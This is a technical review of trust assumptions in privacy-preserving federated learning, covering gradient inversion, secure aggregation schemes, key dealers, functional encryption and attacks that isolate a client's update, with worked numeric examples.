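# Trust assumptions in privacy-preserving federated learning: key dealers, aggregators and the cost of doing without them

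## How federated learning adds up updates, and whom clients must trust

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result, a long vector of numbers called the model update. A server, or aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method around 2016 with mobile phones in mind. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning for next-word prediction.

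Keeping data on the client's device is not enough to keep it private, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Every such protocol still requires trust in some party, whether a dealer that hands out keys, a server that follows the rules, a group of servers that do not share what they know with each other, or the maker of a chip.

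### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the current model, a vector of parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$, which has $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of its error (the direction in parameter space in which the error rises fastest) and takes a short step the opposite way. After one or more passes over its data it has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it returns. The server then takes a weighted average,

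$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples held by all the participating clients together, and the next round begins. In the simplest variant, FedSGD, each client takes only one step, so it can just as well send the gradient itself.

The server can compute that average without the individual terms. If each client multiplies its model by $n_k$ before sending it, the server only has to divide the sum of the resulting vectors by the sum of the counts. McMahan and colleagues observed that the algorithm does not need the source of an update, but they conceded that "some trust of the server" was still necessary.

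### What a single update reveals

A client's update can leak private data. For example, if a model's input is a list of the words a user has typed, the gradient is zero for every other word, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal the user's vocabulary.

Neural network updates can also reveal training data, though less obviously. A neuron in the first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from the input $x$ and passes the result on only if it is positive, a rule known as ReLU. If the error changes with $z$ at rate $c$, then by the chain rule the gradient for the weights $w$ is $c\,x$ and the gradient for the bias $b$ is $c$. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover the training example $x$. With $x = (3, 5)$ and $c = 0.2$, the update contains $(0.6, 1.0)$ and $0.2$, and dividing them gives $(3, 5)$. In a batch, the gradients from different examples are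 added together, so the division works only for a neuron that exactly one example activates.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, apply this repeatedly. After recovering one example, they subtract its contribution from the gradient. That often leaves another neuron with only one example, which they can then recover and subtract. A server that only observed an honestly trained network could recover 94 to 100 percent of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from the photo collection ImageNet, using one update. An earlier single-round attack recovered about half of a batch of 100, and only by tampering with the model. The new attack needs a FedSGD gradient and a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron and uses ReLU. Many image models start with a different kind of layer, and clients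 in federated averaging usually take more than one step.

A more general attack works by trial and error. The attacker invents data, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. According to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), gradient inversion now extends to large batches, to leaks that build up over several rounds, and to language models, where gradients may expose text.

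Other studies have found the threat much smaller. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of gradient leakage, concluded that the threat to practical systems is limited and that even simple processing of the gradients can be an effective defence. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged trial-and-error reconstruction of images improbable in modern vision models, even when the client trains on one picture. Their conclusion does not cover attacks that calculate the data directly, attackers who have already learned what the client's data tend to look like, or servers that alter the model.

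These results are compatible because the amount an update reveals depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the attacker's prior knowledge. Few clients can check all of these in advance. This uncertainty affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy authority found that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project ended without an extension. The pilot used tabular data, so reassuring results about images would not have settled the matter. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi does work on tables, and it recovered a complete batch of 64 records without any tampering.

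### Why a large sum reveals less

Adding updates together blurs each of them, and Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, worked out by how much. Their measure is mutual information: the amount by which seeing the sum reduces an observer's uncertainty about one client's update. If $N$ clients each train on a batch of $B$ examples in one round of FedSGD, the leakage is at most

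$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)\,B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\,\log\frac{N}{N-1} ,$$

where $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary and $C$ is a constant that depends on their distribution. For large $N$ the logarithm is close to $1/N$, so the whole bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of clients. In an experiment with a small image network on the CIFAR10 data set, the estimated leakage fell below 5 percent of the information in a batch once 20 clients took part.

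This result offers limited reassurance because its proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is plainly untrue of phones. The theorem doesn't cover clients with unusual data, who probably have the most to hide. The leakage also grows with the number of training rounds, and most training takes many rounds.

### Secure aggregation and its ideal version

Cryptographers define secure aggregation by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary one run by a perfectly trustworthy party. In the imaginary protocol, every client privately gives its input to that party, which adds the inputs, gives the server the total, and forgets everything else. A real protocol replaces the trusted party with messages between clients and servers. It counts as secure if someone who knew only the total could fabricate messages that look just like the ones an attacker sees in a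 real run, because the real messages then contain nothing useful beyond the total.

The same small example works for every design that follows. Three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9, and the server should learn only their sum, 17. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, and 60 + 57 is also 17. This wrap-around lets a client hide its number perfectly. Suppose the client with 5 adds a secret number drawn evenly from 0 to 99, say 71, and sends 76. Any input from 0 to 99 would fit 76 equally well, given the right secret number. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, the one-time pad, as unconditionally secure as long as the secret number stays secret and is used only once. A real update is a vector of fractions, so clients first round the entries to whole numbers and choose a modulus large enough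 that the true sum doesn't wrap around.

The ideal version needs a rule for clients that disappear mid-round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls the server and some of the clients. The attacker may choose further clients to exclude, but these and the genuine dropouts together must stay within a fixed fraction of all clients. If they do, the trusted party releases one sum over the remaining honest clients; otherwise it stops the round. Without the limit, the attacker could exclude everyone but the client with 9 and receive a "sum" of 9. Releasing only one sum per round is just as important, because an attacker who had both the full total, 17, and the total without that client, 8, could subtract to get 9.

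Even the ideal version allows something close to this across rounds. When a model has nearly finished training, a client's update changes little from one round to the next. If the sum drops from 17 to 12 in a round that the second client misses, the server can guess that the missing value was about 5. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of cryptographic secure aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, points out that such an attack bypasses the protocol because it uses only results the server is supposed to have.

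### Honest-but-curious, malicious and colluding parties

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. Daly and colleagues describe such a party as an intruder or employee who can copy and analyse everything the server receives but cannot install new code on it. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending false messages or inventing participants. Collusion means that parties pool their secrets and everything they have seen.

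Mansouri and colleagues use two security goals, and most designs in this field aim at one or both. *Aggregator obliviousness* means that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing beyond what can be inferred from the sum. If some clients collude with the server, it may learn only the sum of the remaining clients' inputs. In the example, a server colluding with the client that holds 3 can subtract that value to find that the other two inputs add up to 14. If the client with 9 also colludes, the server can work out that the last input is 5. No cryptography can prevent this, because the 5 can be calculated from the correct sum and the colluding clients' inputs.

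*Aggregate integrity* means that a malicious server cannot report a false total without the clients noticing. The survey's definition also requires that malicious clients cannot shift the result far from the honest sum while enough honest clients take part. Neither integrity nor the privacy of clients' numbers guarantees the other, since a server could announce a false total of 18 without learning anyone's number, or the correct total of 17 after reading all three.

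### Three phases, and who can cheat in each

Mansouri and colleagues divide every protocol into setup, protection and aggregation.

During setup, the clients and the server get their keys from a trusted third party or through a procedure they run among themselves. If a key dealer keeps copies of the keys or passes them to the server, the rest of the protocol is pointless. Clients that exchange keys directly need a public key infrastructure (PKI), a directory that binds each public key to a real participant. Whoever controls the directory can insert false entries. A server may also enrol Sybil clients, which are fake clients that it controls. If two of the three clients in the example are fake, the server can subtract their inputs from the total to get the real client's input.

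In the protection phase, each client encrypts, masks or splits its update on its own machine and sends the result. A malicious client can submit garbage or an update designed to plant a hidden fault in the model. The server cannot easily check for either, because the protocol hides individual updates from it. The server can also cheat at this stage by sending clients doctored models, so that only its target's update survives in the sum.

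During aggregation, the server combines the protected updates and recovers their total. A malicious server can report the wrong total or pretend that some clients have dropped out. In designs with several servers, the servers can pool their pieces to reconstruct individual updates. Some designs need a key authority or a committee of clients to help unlock the total, and either can do harm by refusing to help or by unlocking too much.

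### Secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces so that a set number of them (the threshold) recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. In the simplest version, the pieces add up to the secret. The client with 5 can send 62 to one server and 43 to another, since 62 + 43 = 105, which is 5 modulo 100. If the others split 3 into 20 and 83, and 9 into 71 and 38, the first server's pieces add up to 53 and the second's to 64, modulo 100. Adding these gives 117, which is 17 modulo 100, and neither server has seen an input. This version needs every piece, but Shamir's scheme tolerates missing ones by hiding the secret in a polynomial. For a threshold of two, the client picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, such as $f(x) = 5 + 7x$, and hands out the points $f(1) = 12$, $f(2) = 19$ and $f(3) = 26$. Any two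 points determine the line and therefore the secret, while one point is compatible with every possible secret. For a threshold $t$, the polynomial has degree $t-1$, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime number.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. In an additive scheme, anyone can combine the encryptions of 3, 5 and 9 into an encryption of 17 without a decryption key. As Liu and colleagues explain, schemes that support only one operation are usually faster than those that support arbitrary calculations, and aggregation needs only addition. The weak point of an ordinary scheme is that whoever can decrypt the total can also decrypt each client's contribution. Schemes made for aggregation therefore give each client a different encryption key and give the server a key that decrypts only the combination of all the clients' encrypted updates.

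Differential privacy deals with a different problem, namely what the sum itself reveals. It requires random noise in the result, enough that one client's data can hardly change what comes out. Formally, for any two data sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one client's data, and any set $S$ of possible outputs, a randomised procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta ,$$

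where small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong protection. Secure aggregation on its own does not stop an attacker from testing whether a particular record was in the training data, so designers often combine the two.

If the server adds the noise, clients must trust it to do so honestly. Daly and colleagues report that Google has released more than thirty Gboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69, on the assumption that the server does this. At the lower end, one client's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$, while at the upper end the factor is almost 900,000, which is close to no worst-case guarantee. Clients can instead each add a little noise before secure aggregation, so that they don't have to trust the server to add it. Google did so for a model that selects text on Android phones,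 but the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

### A few organisations or millions of phones

How much these trust assumptions matter depends on who the clients are. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, with good connections and few failures. Liu and colleagues put their number at between two and about a hundred. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly billions of them, and any of them may drop out at any time. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, with an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less. A protocol that stalls when one client leaves may suit five hospitals, but it is useless for phones.

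The risks also differ. Organisations usually know one another and can sign contracts, but there are so few of them that a handful of colluders can isolate a victim's update. A phone owner is one of thousands of participants in a round, which hides the owner's update well if the others are real, but the owner cannot check whether they are.

### What the basic schemes require

The survey by Mansouri and colleagues covers 37 proposals for federated learning and traces them to four basic schemes. One of these, functional encryption, uses decryption keys that reveal only a chosen function of the encrypted inputs, in this case their sum. In the table, $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the length of the update, and the last column shows how a client's computation and communication grow.

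| Basic scheme | Trusted third party | Works if a client drops out | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | PKI | No | $n + m$ |
| Additive homomorphic encryption | Key dealer, at setup only | No | $m$ |
| Functional encryption | Key dealer that stays online | Yes | $m$ |
| Secret sharing among several aggregators | None | Yes | $n \times m$ |

The survey also classifies masking as encryption, but masking needs only the directory. The two schemes that need a dealer also keep a client's overhead from rising with the number of clients. Secret sharing needs neither dealer nor directory, but it uses more of the client's bandwidth because every share is as long as the update itself. The product $n \times m$ assumes as many shares as clients; with two or three aggregators, the factor is two or three. The uploads are still large, since *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) puts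 modern models at tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. At four bytes per parameter, a phone uploading at 1 megabyte per second takes 40 seconds to send one share of a ten-million-parameter update and nearly seven minutes to send ten.

"None" in the table also slightly understates the trust that secret sharing requires. Each client needs a secure channel to each aggregator, and somebody has to vouch for the keys behind those channels. Instead of trusting a dealer, clients must trust the aggregators not to combine their shares, which may be easier or harder depending on who runs the aggregators.

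These are the basic versions of the schemes, and much of the later research has tried to change one entry in the table without making the others worse. Evaluating each design therefore means asking whom the clients trust and for what, what is revealed if that party cheats or fails, and how much doing without it would increase computation or communication, or reduce dropout tolerance or model quality.

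## A trusted dealer that hands out keys once

The simplest way to produce keys that reveal only a total is to let one trusted party, the key dealer, choose them all. In the running example, the dealer gives the three clients the keys 41, 77 and 62 and gives the server 20. The four keys add up to 200, which is 0 modulo 100. Each client adds its key to its input, so the server receives 3 + 41 = 44, 5 + 77 = 82 and 9 + 62 = 71. The server adds these to its own key and gets 217, which is 17 modulo 100.

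The server cannot learn anything about the second client's input from the 82 alone. But the dealer knows that this client's key is 77, so if it ever sees the 82, it can subtract the key to get the input, 5.

Like any one-time pad, these keys are safe to use only once. If the client's input rises to 6 in the next round and the client uses 77 again, it sends 83, and the server can see that the input rose by 1. The dealer would therefore have to send every client a new key the same length as its update before each round. Two schemes from the early 2010s avoid this by deriving fresh masks from a permanent key, so the dealer can go offline after setup.

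### Masks that change with the round number

In *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*, Shi, Chan and colleagues (2011) called their approach private stream aggregation. One intended use was smart electricity metering. A reading every 15 minutes can reveal when a household sleeps, but the grid operator can do much of its work with totals across households.

Their scheme works with the powers of a number $g$ in a system where multiplication wraps around, such as arithmetic modulo a large prime. The exponents wrap around too, at a publicly known prime. The dealer picks client keys $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a server key $s_0$ that together sum to zero modulo that prime. A public hash function $H$ turns the round number $t$ into an unpredictable element $H(t)$, which anyone can compute. Client $i$ then encrypts its input $x_{i,t}$ as

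$$c_{i,t} = g^{x_{i,t}} \cdot H(t)^{s_i} .$$

The second factor is the mask. It changes every round because $H(t)$ does, although $s_i$ stays the same. The server multiplies all the ciphertexts together with its own factor:

$$H(t)^{s_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,t} = g^{\sum_i x_{i,t}} \cdot H(t)^{s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_n} = g^{\sum_i x_{i,t}} .$$

The masks cancel because their exponents sum to zero. Shi and colleagues proved that the server learns only the sum if the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, which roughly means that nobody can efficiently tell the masks from random elements. The proof treats $H$ as a perfectly random function.

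It also assumes that a client encrypts only once per round number. Two ciphertexts a client makes with the same $H(t)$ have the same mask, so dividing one by the other reveals the difference between the inputs. A malicious server could announce an old round number again, so clients need to keep track of the numbers themselves. To avoid reusing a mask within a round, each entry of a model update needs its own label, such as the round number combined with the entry's position.

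The server now has $g^{17}$ and must recover the exponent, 17. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for large exponents. In a toy system with $g = 2$ and arithmetic modulo 47, the server would get 36 and try powers of 2 until it found that $2^{17}$ is 36. If each of $n$ clients holds a number from 0 to $\Delta$, a good search takes about $\sqrt{n\Delta}$ steps. Shi and colleagues estimated 0.3 seconds for a thousand clients that each send one bit, even when the server tries every possible sum. If those clients send 16-bit inputs instead, the faster search needs about 8,000 steps, and the server must repeat it for each of the millions of entries in an update. Encryption is also slow at that scale. At their estimate of 0.6 milliseconds per number, a client would need 100 minutes to encrypt ten million entries.

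Shi and colleagues also wanted the sum to satisfy differential privacy without a trusted server to add the noise. Each client instead adds noise with probability $\ln(1/\delta)/(\gamma n)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $\gamma$ is the fraction assumed to be honest. With a thousand clients, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, about 14 clients add noise on average, and the chance that no honest client does so is at most 0.001. For a fixed $\gamma$, the error in the total does not grow with the number of clients. But if the honest fraction is smaller than $\gamma$, the guarantee no longer holds, because colluders can subtract their own noise.

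### How Joye and Libert avoid the search

Joye and Libert (2013), in *A Scalable Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*, kept the zero-sum keys but moved the calculation to a setting where the server can read the exponent directly. The dealer picks two large secret primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $N = pq$, and everyone calculates modulo $N^2$. The encryption formula becomes

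$$c_{i,t} = (1 + x_{i,t} N) \cdot H(t)^{s_i} \bmod N^2 .$$

The keys are whole numbers about twice as long as $N$, and they sum to exactly zero. They cannot merely sum to zero modulo the point where the exponents wrap around, because only the dealer may know that point. As before, the masks cancel when the server multiplies everything together:

$$H(t)^{s_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,t} \equiv \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + x_{i,t} N) \equiv 1 + N \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{i,t} \pmod{N^2} .$$

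The last step works because the remaining terms in the expanded product are all multiples of $N^2$, so they are zero modulo $N^2$. The server subtracts 1 and divides by $N$ to get the sum. For example, if $N = 35$, the inputs 3, 5 and 9 become 106, 176 and 316. Their product is 596 modulo 1225, and $(596 - 1)/35 = 17$.

The sum is still in an exponent here, since $1 + xN$ equals $(1+N)^x$ modulo $N^2$, but computing the discrete logarithm of a power of $1+N$ takes only a subtraction and a division. The masks also have a component for which the discrete logarithm remains hard. Privacy rests on the assumption that nobody can tell $N$-th powers modulo $N^2$ from other numbers without knowing the factors of $N$.

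The total must stay below $N$, which is not a practical limit when $N$ has 2,048 bits. Clients can compute their masks in advance, so each ciphertext needs only one multiplication once the data are ready.

The main drawback is the size of the ciphertexts. A ciphertext modulo $N^2$ is 512 bytes, so encrypting ten million 16-bit entries one by one would turn a 20-megabyte update into about 5 gigabytes. Mansouri and colleagues therefore called for efficient ways to pack several entries into one ciphertext. With a thousand clients, each entry needs 26 bits to leave room for the sum, so 78 entries fit into one ciphertext and the upload shrinks to about 66 megabytes.

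### What a leaked or dishonest dealer exposes

The dealer's work ends after setup, but any copies of the keys that it keeps remain dangerous. Since $H$ is public, anyone who has $s_i$ can compute client $i$'s mask for any round, divide it out and read the input. This includes past rounds if somebody recorded the ciphertexts, so a break-in at the dealer in the third year of a project can expose updates from the first. A leak of the full list of keys exposes every client. A leaked server key lets an eavesdropper with all the ciphertexts compute the totals, but not the individual inputs. Deleting the keys after setup would prevent later leaks, but clients cannot check that the dealer has done so.

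A dealer can also spoil the result. With one-time keys, if the dealer gives the server a key of 21 instead of 20, the total changes from 17 to 18 and nobody can tell. In the Joye-Libert scheme, keys that don't sum to zero leave a random-looking factor in the product, so the division by $N$ almost certainly fails. The server then notices the problem but gets no total.

The factors of $N$ give a Joye-Libert dealer a second way to read updates, even if it has never seen the clients' keys. Let $\varphi = (p-1)(q-1)$. Raising a ciphertext to the power $\varphi$ modulo $N^2$ always gives a number of the form $1 + aN$. Dividing $a$ by $\varphi$ modulo $N$ then gives

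$$y_t = x_{i,t} + k_t\, s_i \bmod N ,$$

where the dealer can compute $k_t$ from $H(t)$ by the same steps. The encryption has become a linear equation with two unknowns. If the dealer knows the client's input in one round, it can solve for $s_i$ modulo $N$ and read all the others.

It may not need even that, because two ciphertexts from the same client give two equations with the same $s_i$. If the inputs are less than half as long as $N$, usually only one pair of inputs fits both equations, and standard lattice methods find it quickly. Inputs packed to nearly the full length of $N$ require more equations, but a large update supplies thousands. Removing the dealer from the Joye-Libert scheme therefore means ensuring that nobody knows the full set of keys or the factors of $N$. The scheme by Shi and colleagues has no secret factors, so its dealer is easier to replace.

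### One missing client blocks the sum

If the second client drops out, the server adds 44, 71 and its own 20 and gets 35 modulo 100, although the two remaining inputs sum to 12. The other keys don't cancel without the missing key, 77, and the server doesn't know that key, so the true total could be anything. In the reusable schemes, a leftover factor $H(t)^{-s_2}$ hides the result just as well. A malicious client can therefore stop every round by staying silent.

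Shi and colleagues argued that their definition of privacy makes this unavoidable. A server that could decrypt the sum for a subset of clients could do so even when all clients had answered, then subtract it from the full total to learn the sum for the rest. A scheme that tolerates dropouts therefore needs another way to limit which sums the server can decrypt. *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2011) gave a construction that tolerates failures and lets clients join efficiently. Joye and Libert noted that their scheme could serve as a building block for it.

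In the basic schemes, the dealer must also repeat the setup whenever a client joins or leaves. Mansouri and colleagues blamed this inflexibility for the schemes' limited use in federated learning, but considered them promising because clients can use the same keys for many rounds.

### Clients that generate the keys together

Shi and colleagues already allowed the participants to replace the dealer with a multiparty computation, in which they exchange messages to compute a joint result without revealing their secrets. This can be simple when the keys must sum to zero. Each pair of participants, counting the server as a participant, agrees on a random number. One adds it to its key and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when all the keys are added together.

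The keys from the example could arise like this. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 30, clients 1 and 3 on 25, and clients 2 and 3 on 50. With the server, the three clients agree on 86, 57 and 37. Modulo 100, the keys are then:

- Client 1: 30 + 25 + 86 = 41
- Client 2: −30 + 50 + 57 = 77
- Client 3: −25 − 50 + 37 = 62
- Server: −86 − 57 − 37 = 20

Mansouri and colleagues describe this construction for pairwise masks, which clients must renew every round. The same keys can last until the group changes if clients use them as exponents in private stream aggregation.

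Participants can agree on the numbers through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties each publish a value and derive a shared secret from their own private value and the other's public one. This takes two message steps, in which every client uploads a public key and the server forwards the list. With a thousand clients and 32-byte keys, each client downloads about 32 kilobytes and the server sends a total of about 32 megabytes. At 0.3 milliseconds per agreement, the estimate Shi and colleagues used for a fast elliptic curve, a client needs about a third of a second to compute all its shared secrets. Traffic per client grows linearly with the number of clients, and total traffic grows quadratically. Clients still have to trust a public key infrastructure.

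Inria's *Implement Secure Aggregation* describes how declearn, the French research institute's federated learning library, sets up Joye-Libert keys between server and clients with the X3DH key exchange protocol. Its developers assume that the clients have already exchanged long-lived identity keys. Inria's *Integration MP-SPDZ server-key generation and Joye-Libert secure aggregation* is a code change that lets Fed-BioMed, a framework for healthcare research, generate the server key with the multiparty computation toolkit MP-SPDZ.

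The modulus $N$ needs the same care. Inria's *Secure Aggregation Integration* (2022) describes a plan for Fed-BioMed in which the parties negotiate both $N$ and the server key. For each later experiment, they could reuse $N$ and negotiate only a new server key. This saves work, but anyone who obtained the factors of $N$ could attack the updates from every experiment that used it.

### A collector in place of the dealer

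*Private and Dynamic Time-Series Data Aggregation with Trust Relaxation* (Leontiadis, Elkhiyaoui and Molva, 2014) lets each client choose its own Joye-Libert key without coordinating with anyone. The keys then no longer sum to a value the server holds, so a new party, the collector, helps remove the masks in each round.

The server picks a secret $a$ and publishes $H(t)^a$. Each client sends its usual ciphertext to the server. It also raises the published value to the power of its own key and sends the result, $H(t)^{a s_i}$, to the collector over a secure channel. The collector multiplies these values together and passes the product to the server. The server raises the product of the ciphertexts to the power $a$ and divides by the collector's value:

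$$\frac{\left(\prod_i c_{i,t}\right)^a}{H(t)^{a \sum_i s_i}} \equiv \left(1 + N\sum_i x_{i,t}\right)^a \equiv 1 + aN \sum_i x_{i,t} \pmod{N^2} .$$

Subtracting 1, dividing by $N$ and then dividing by $a$ modulo $N$ leaves the sum. Clients can join, leave or fail without the others needing new keys, as long as the server and the collector combine values from the same set of clients.

In exchange, the collector has to be online in every round and must never collude with the server. If the collector gave the server a single client's value, the server could apply the same calculation to that client's ciphertext and read the input. Leontiadis and colleagues also assumed that all parties follow the protocol. For the packed update of 66 megabytes, each client would also have to upload twice as much and download another 66 megabytes of published values.

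The design, though described as having "no key dealer", still relies on a trusted third party, which generates $N$ and then goes offline. That party doesn't know the clients' keys, but if it kept the factors of $N$ and saw the ciphertexts, it could use the linear equations above to recover the inputs.

### Key exchange without computational assumptions

All of these reusable schemes are secure only if some calculation is infeasible. Information theorists study secure aggregation that would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, which requires fresh one-time keys for every entry of every update. Recent work often assumes that a trusted party distributes these keys and does not count the communication this takes. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, listed nine earlier papers that assume such a party.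 They replaced it with messages between the clients and counted the traffic.

Their result concerns $n$ clients, of whom up to $T$ may collude with the server. For each entry of the sum, let $R_Z$ be the total number of random values that the clients generate, $R_K$ the number they send each other to set up keys, and $R_A$ the number they send to the server. Yi and colleagues proved that

$$R_Z \ge \frac{n(n-1)}{n-T}, \qquad R_K \ge \frac{n(n-1)}{n-T}, \qquad R_A \ge n ,$$

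and gave a scheme that reaches all three minimums at once. No cleverer way of exchanging keys can do better. The scheme needs only independent keys shared between pairs of clients.

Without a dealer, colluders know $T$ of the $n$ parts that make up an honest client's mask. The remaining parts have to hide the whole input, so each must be $n/(n-T)$ times as large as it would be without collusion. A dealer could avoid this increase by picking $n-1$ random keys and choosing the last one so that they all sum to zero. Each colluder would then know only its own key.

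For 100 clients and updates of 40 megabytes, the formula gives the following key traffic, on top of the 40 megabytes that each client sends to the server:

| Possible colluders | Key values sent per entry, all clients | Key data sent by each client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 40 MB |
| 50 | 198 | 79 MB |
| 90 | 990 | 396 MB |
| 98 | 4,950 | 1.98 GB |

Clients can exchange the keys before training, but they need new ones for every round. The theorem covers up to 98 colluders because 99 could work out the last client's input from the sum.

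The result also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, that every pair of clients has a private channel, and that all clients respond. If public-key encryption provides the channels, security again depends on a computational assumption. If that assumption is acceptable, clients can derive the pairwise keys by Diffie-Hellman instead of sending long keys, but the server still cannot recover the sum if a client drops out.

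## An online key authority and its replacement by the clients

In the basic dealer schemes, one missing client blocks the sum because the server holds a single key that works only for the full set of clients. A dealer that stayed online, known as a key authority, could give the server a new key each round to match the clients that had responded. HybridAlpha, a system that a team at IBM published in 2019, relies on such an authority. *DeTrust-FL* (Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2022), by much of the same team, tries to have the clients do the authority's work.

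### Decryption keys for weighted sums

Both systems use functional encryption, in which a decryption key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The function here is a weighted sum, $\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is client $i$'s input and $y_i$ is its weight. At setup, the authority gives each client a secret $s_i$ and keeps the full list as its master key. In a simple one-time version, client $i$ sends $c_i = x_i + s_i$. The server submits the weights it wants, and the authority returns the key

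$$dk_y = \sum_i y_i s_i .$$

The server then calculates $\sum_i y_i c_i - dk_y$, which equals $\sum_i y_i x_i$.

Suppose the three clients have the secrets 41, 77 and 62, as before, so they send 44, 82 and 71. For the weights (1, 1, 1), the authority returns 180, which is 80 modulo 100. The server subtracts 80 from the ciphertext total of 197 and gets 117, or 17. If client 2 drops out, the server requests the key for the weights (1, 0, 1) instead, and the other clients don't have to do anything. That key is 41 + 62 = 103, or 3. The server then computes 44 + 71 − 3 = 112, or 12, the correct sum of the two remaining inputs.

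The formula also works for the weights (0, 1, 0). The authority would return 77, and the server would get 82 − 77 = 5, which is client 2's input. The authority therefore has to check every request. In HybridAlpha, the inference prevention module does this by making sure that each sum includes a minimum number of updates.

Counting clients does not by itself stop the server from learning one client's input. If three clients have inputs 3, 5 and 9, the weights (1, 100, 1) give 3 + 500 + 9 = 512. When every input must be below 50 and the modulus is large, the server can recover client 2's input, 5, and the sum of the other two, 12. The authority can prevent this by allowing only the weights 0 and 1, provided that clients scale their updates by their example counts before encrypting them.

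The authority also has to stay online, which Mansouri and colleagues name as the disadvantage of functional encryption. If it goes offline, the server cannot get a key for a new set of clients. It is also exposed to attack for the whole project, and anyone who breaks in can use the master key to decrypt every recorded update, just as they could with a dealer's copies of the keys.

### Three ways to single out a client

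Xu and colleagues consider three attacks that recover one client's update from sums. The request for (0, 1, 0) is an isolation attack, because it selects only client 2. Collusion makes such an attack harder to spot, because the request can include more than one client. The weights (1, 1, 0) give the server the sum of the first two clients' updates, which is 8. If client 1 colludes with the server, they can subtract client 1's update of 3 to get client 2's update of 5.

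In a replay attack, the server mixes ciphertexts from different rounds. Say client 2's input rises from 5 to 6 in the second round. The server combines the new ciphertext with the old ones from clients 1 and 3 and decrypts 3 + 6 + 9 = 18. Subtracting the first round's total, 17, shows that client 2's input rose by 1.

This attack works against reusable multi-input functional encryption, which HybridAlpha uses, because nothing ties a ciphertext to its round. Multi-client functional encryption adds a label, such as the round number $t$. In simplified form, client $i$ sends $g^{x_{i,t}} H(t)^{s_i}$, as in private stream aggregation. The server raises each ciphertext to the power of the client's weight, multiplies the results together and divides by $H(t)^{dk_y}$. If the ciphertexts come from different rounds, the masks $H(t)^{s_i}$ don't cancel. *Flexible Threshold Multi-client Functional Encryption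 for Inner Product in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Han and Chen, 2025) lists two designs from 2024 that still lack this protection.

Although the label ties ciphertexts to one another, the key $dk_y$ works in every round because it depends only on the secrets and the weights. Once the server has keys for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), it can apply both to any later round in which all three clients take part. If the two sums are 17 and 12, the server subtracts them and learns that client 2's input is 5. An authority can prevent this by releasing only $H(t)^{dk_y}$, which is useless in other rounds, but then it must be online for every round. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption, Revisited*, found that existing systems had security problems because they misused multi-input encryption. They proposed using a new instance of a different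 scheme for each subset of clients, so that a key for clients 1 and 3 cannot decrypt ciphertexts made for all three.

A disaggregation attack is the comparison of totals across rounds that even ideal secure aggregation allows. Let $S_1$ be the total of a round with every client and $S_2$ the total of the next round, which client 2 misses. Then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{2,1} + \sum_{i \ne 2} (x_{i,1} - x_{i,2}) .$$

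The server subtracts the second total, 12, from the first, 17, and estimates client 2's update as 5. This is exact only if the other clients' updates stay at 3 and 9. If they rise to 4 and 10, the second total is 14 and the server estimates 3 instead. The error equals the total change in the other clients' updates.

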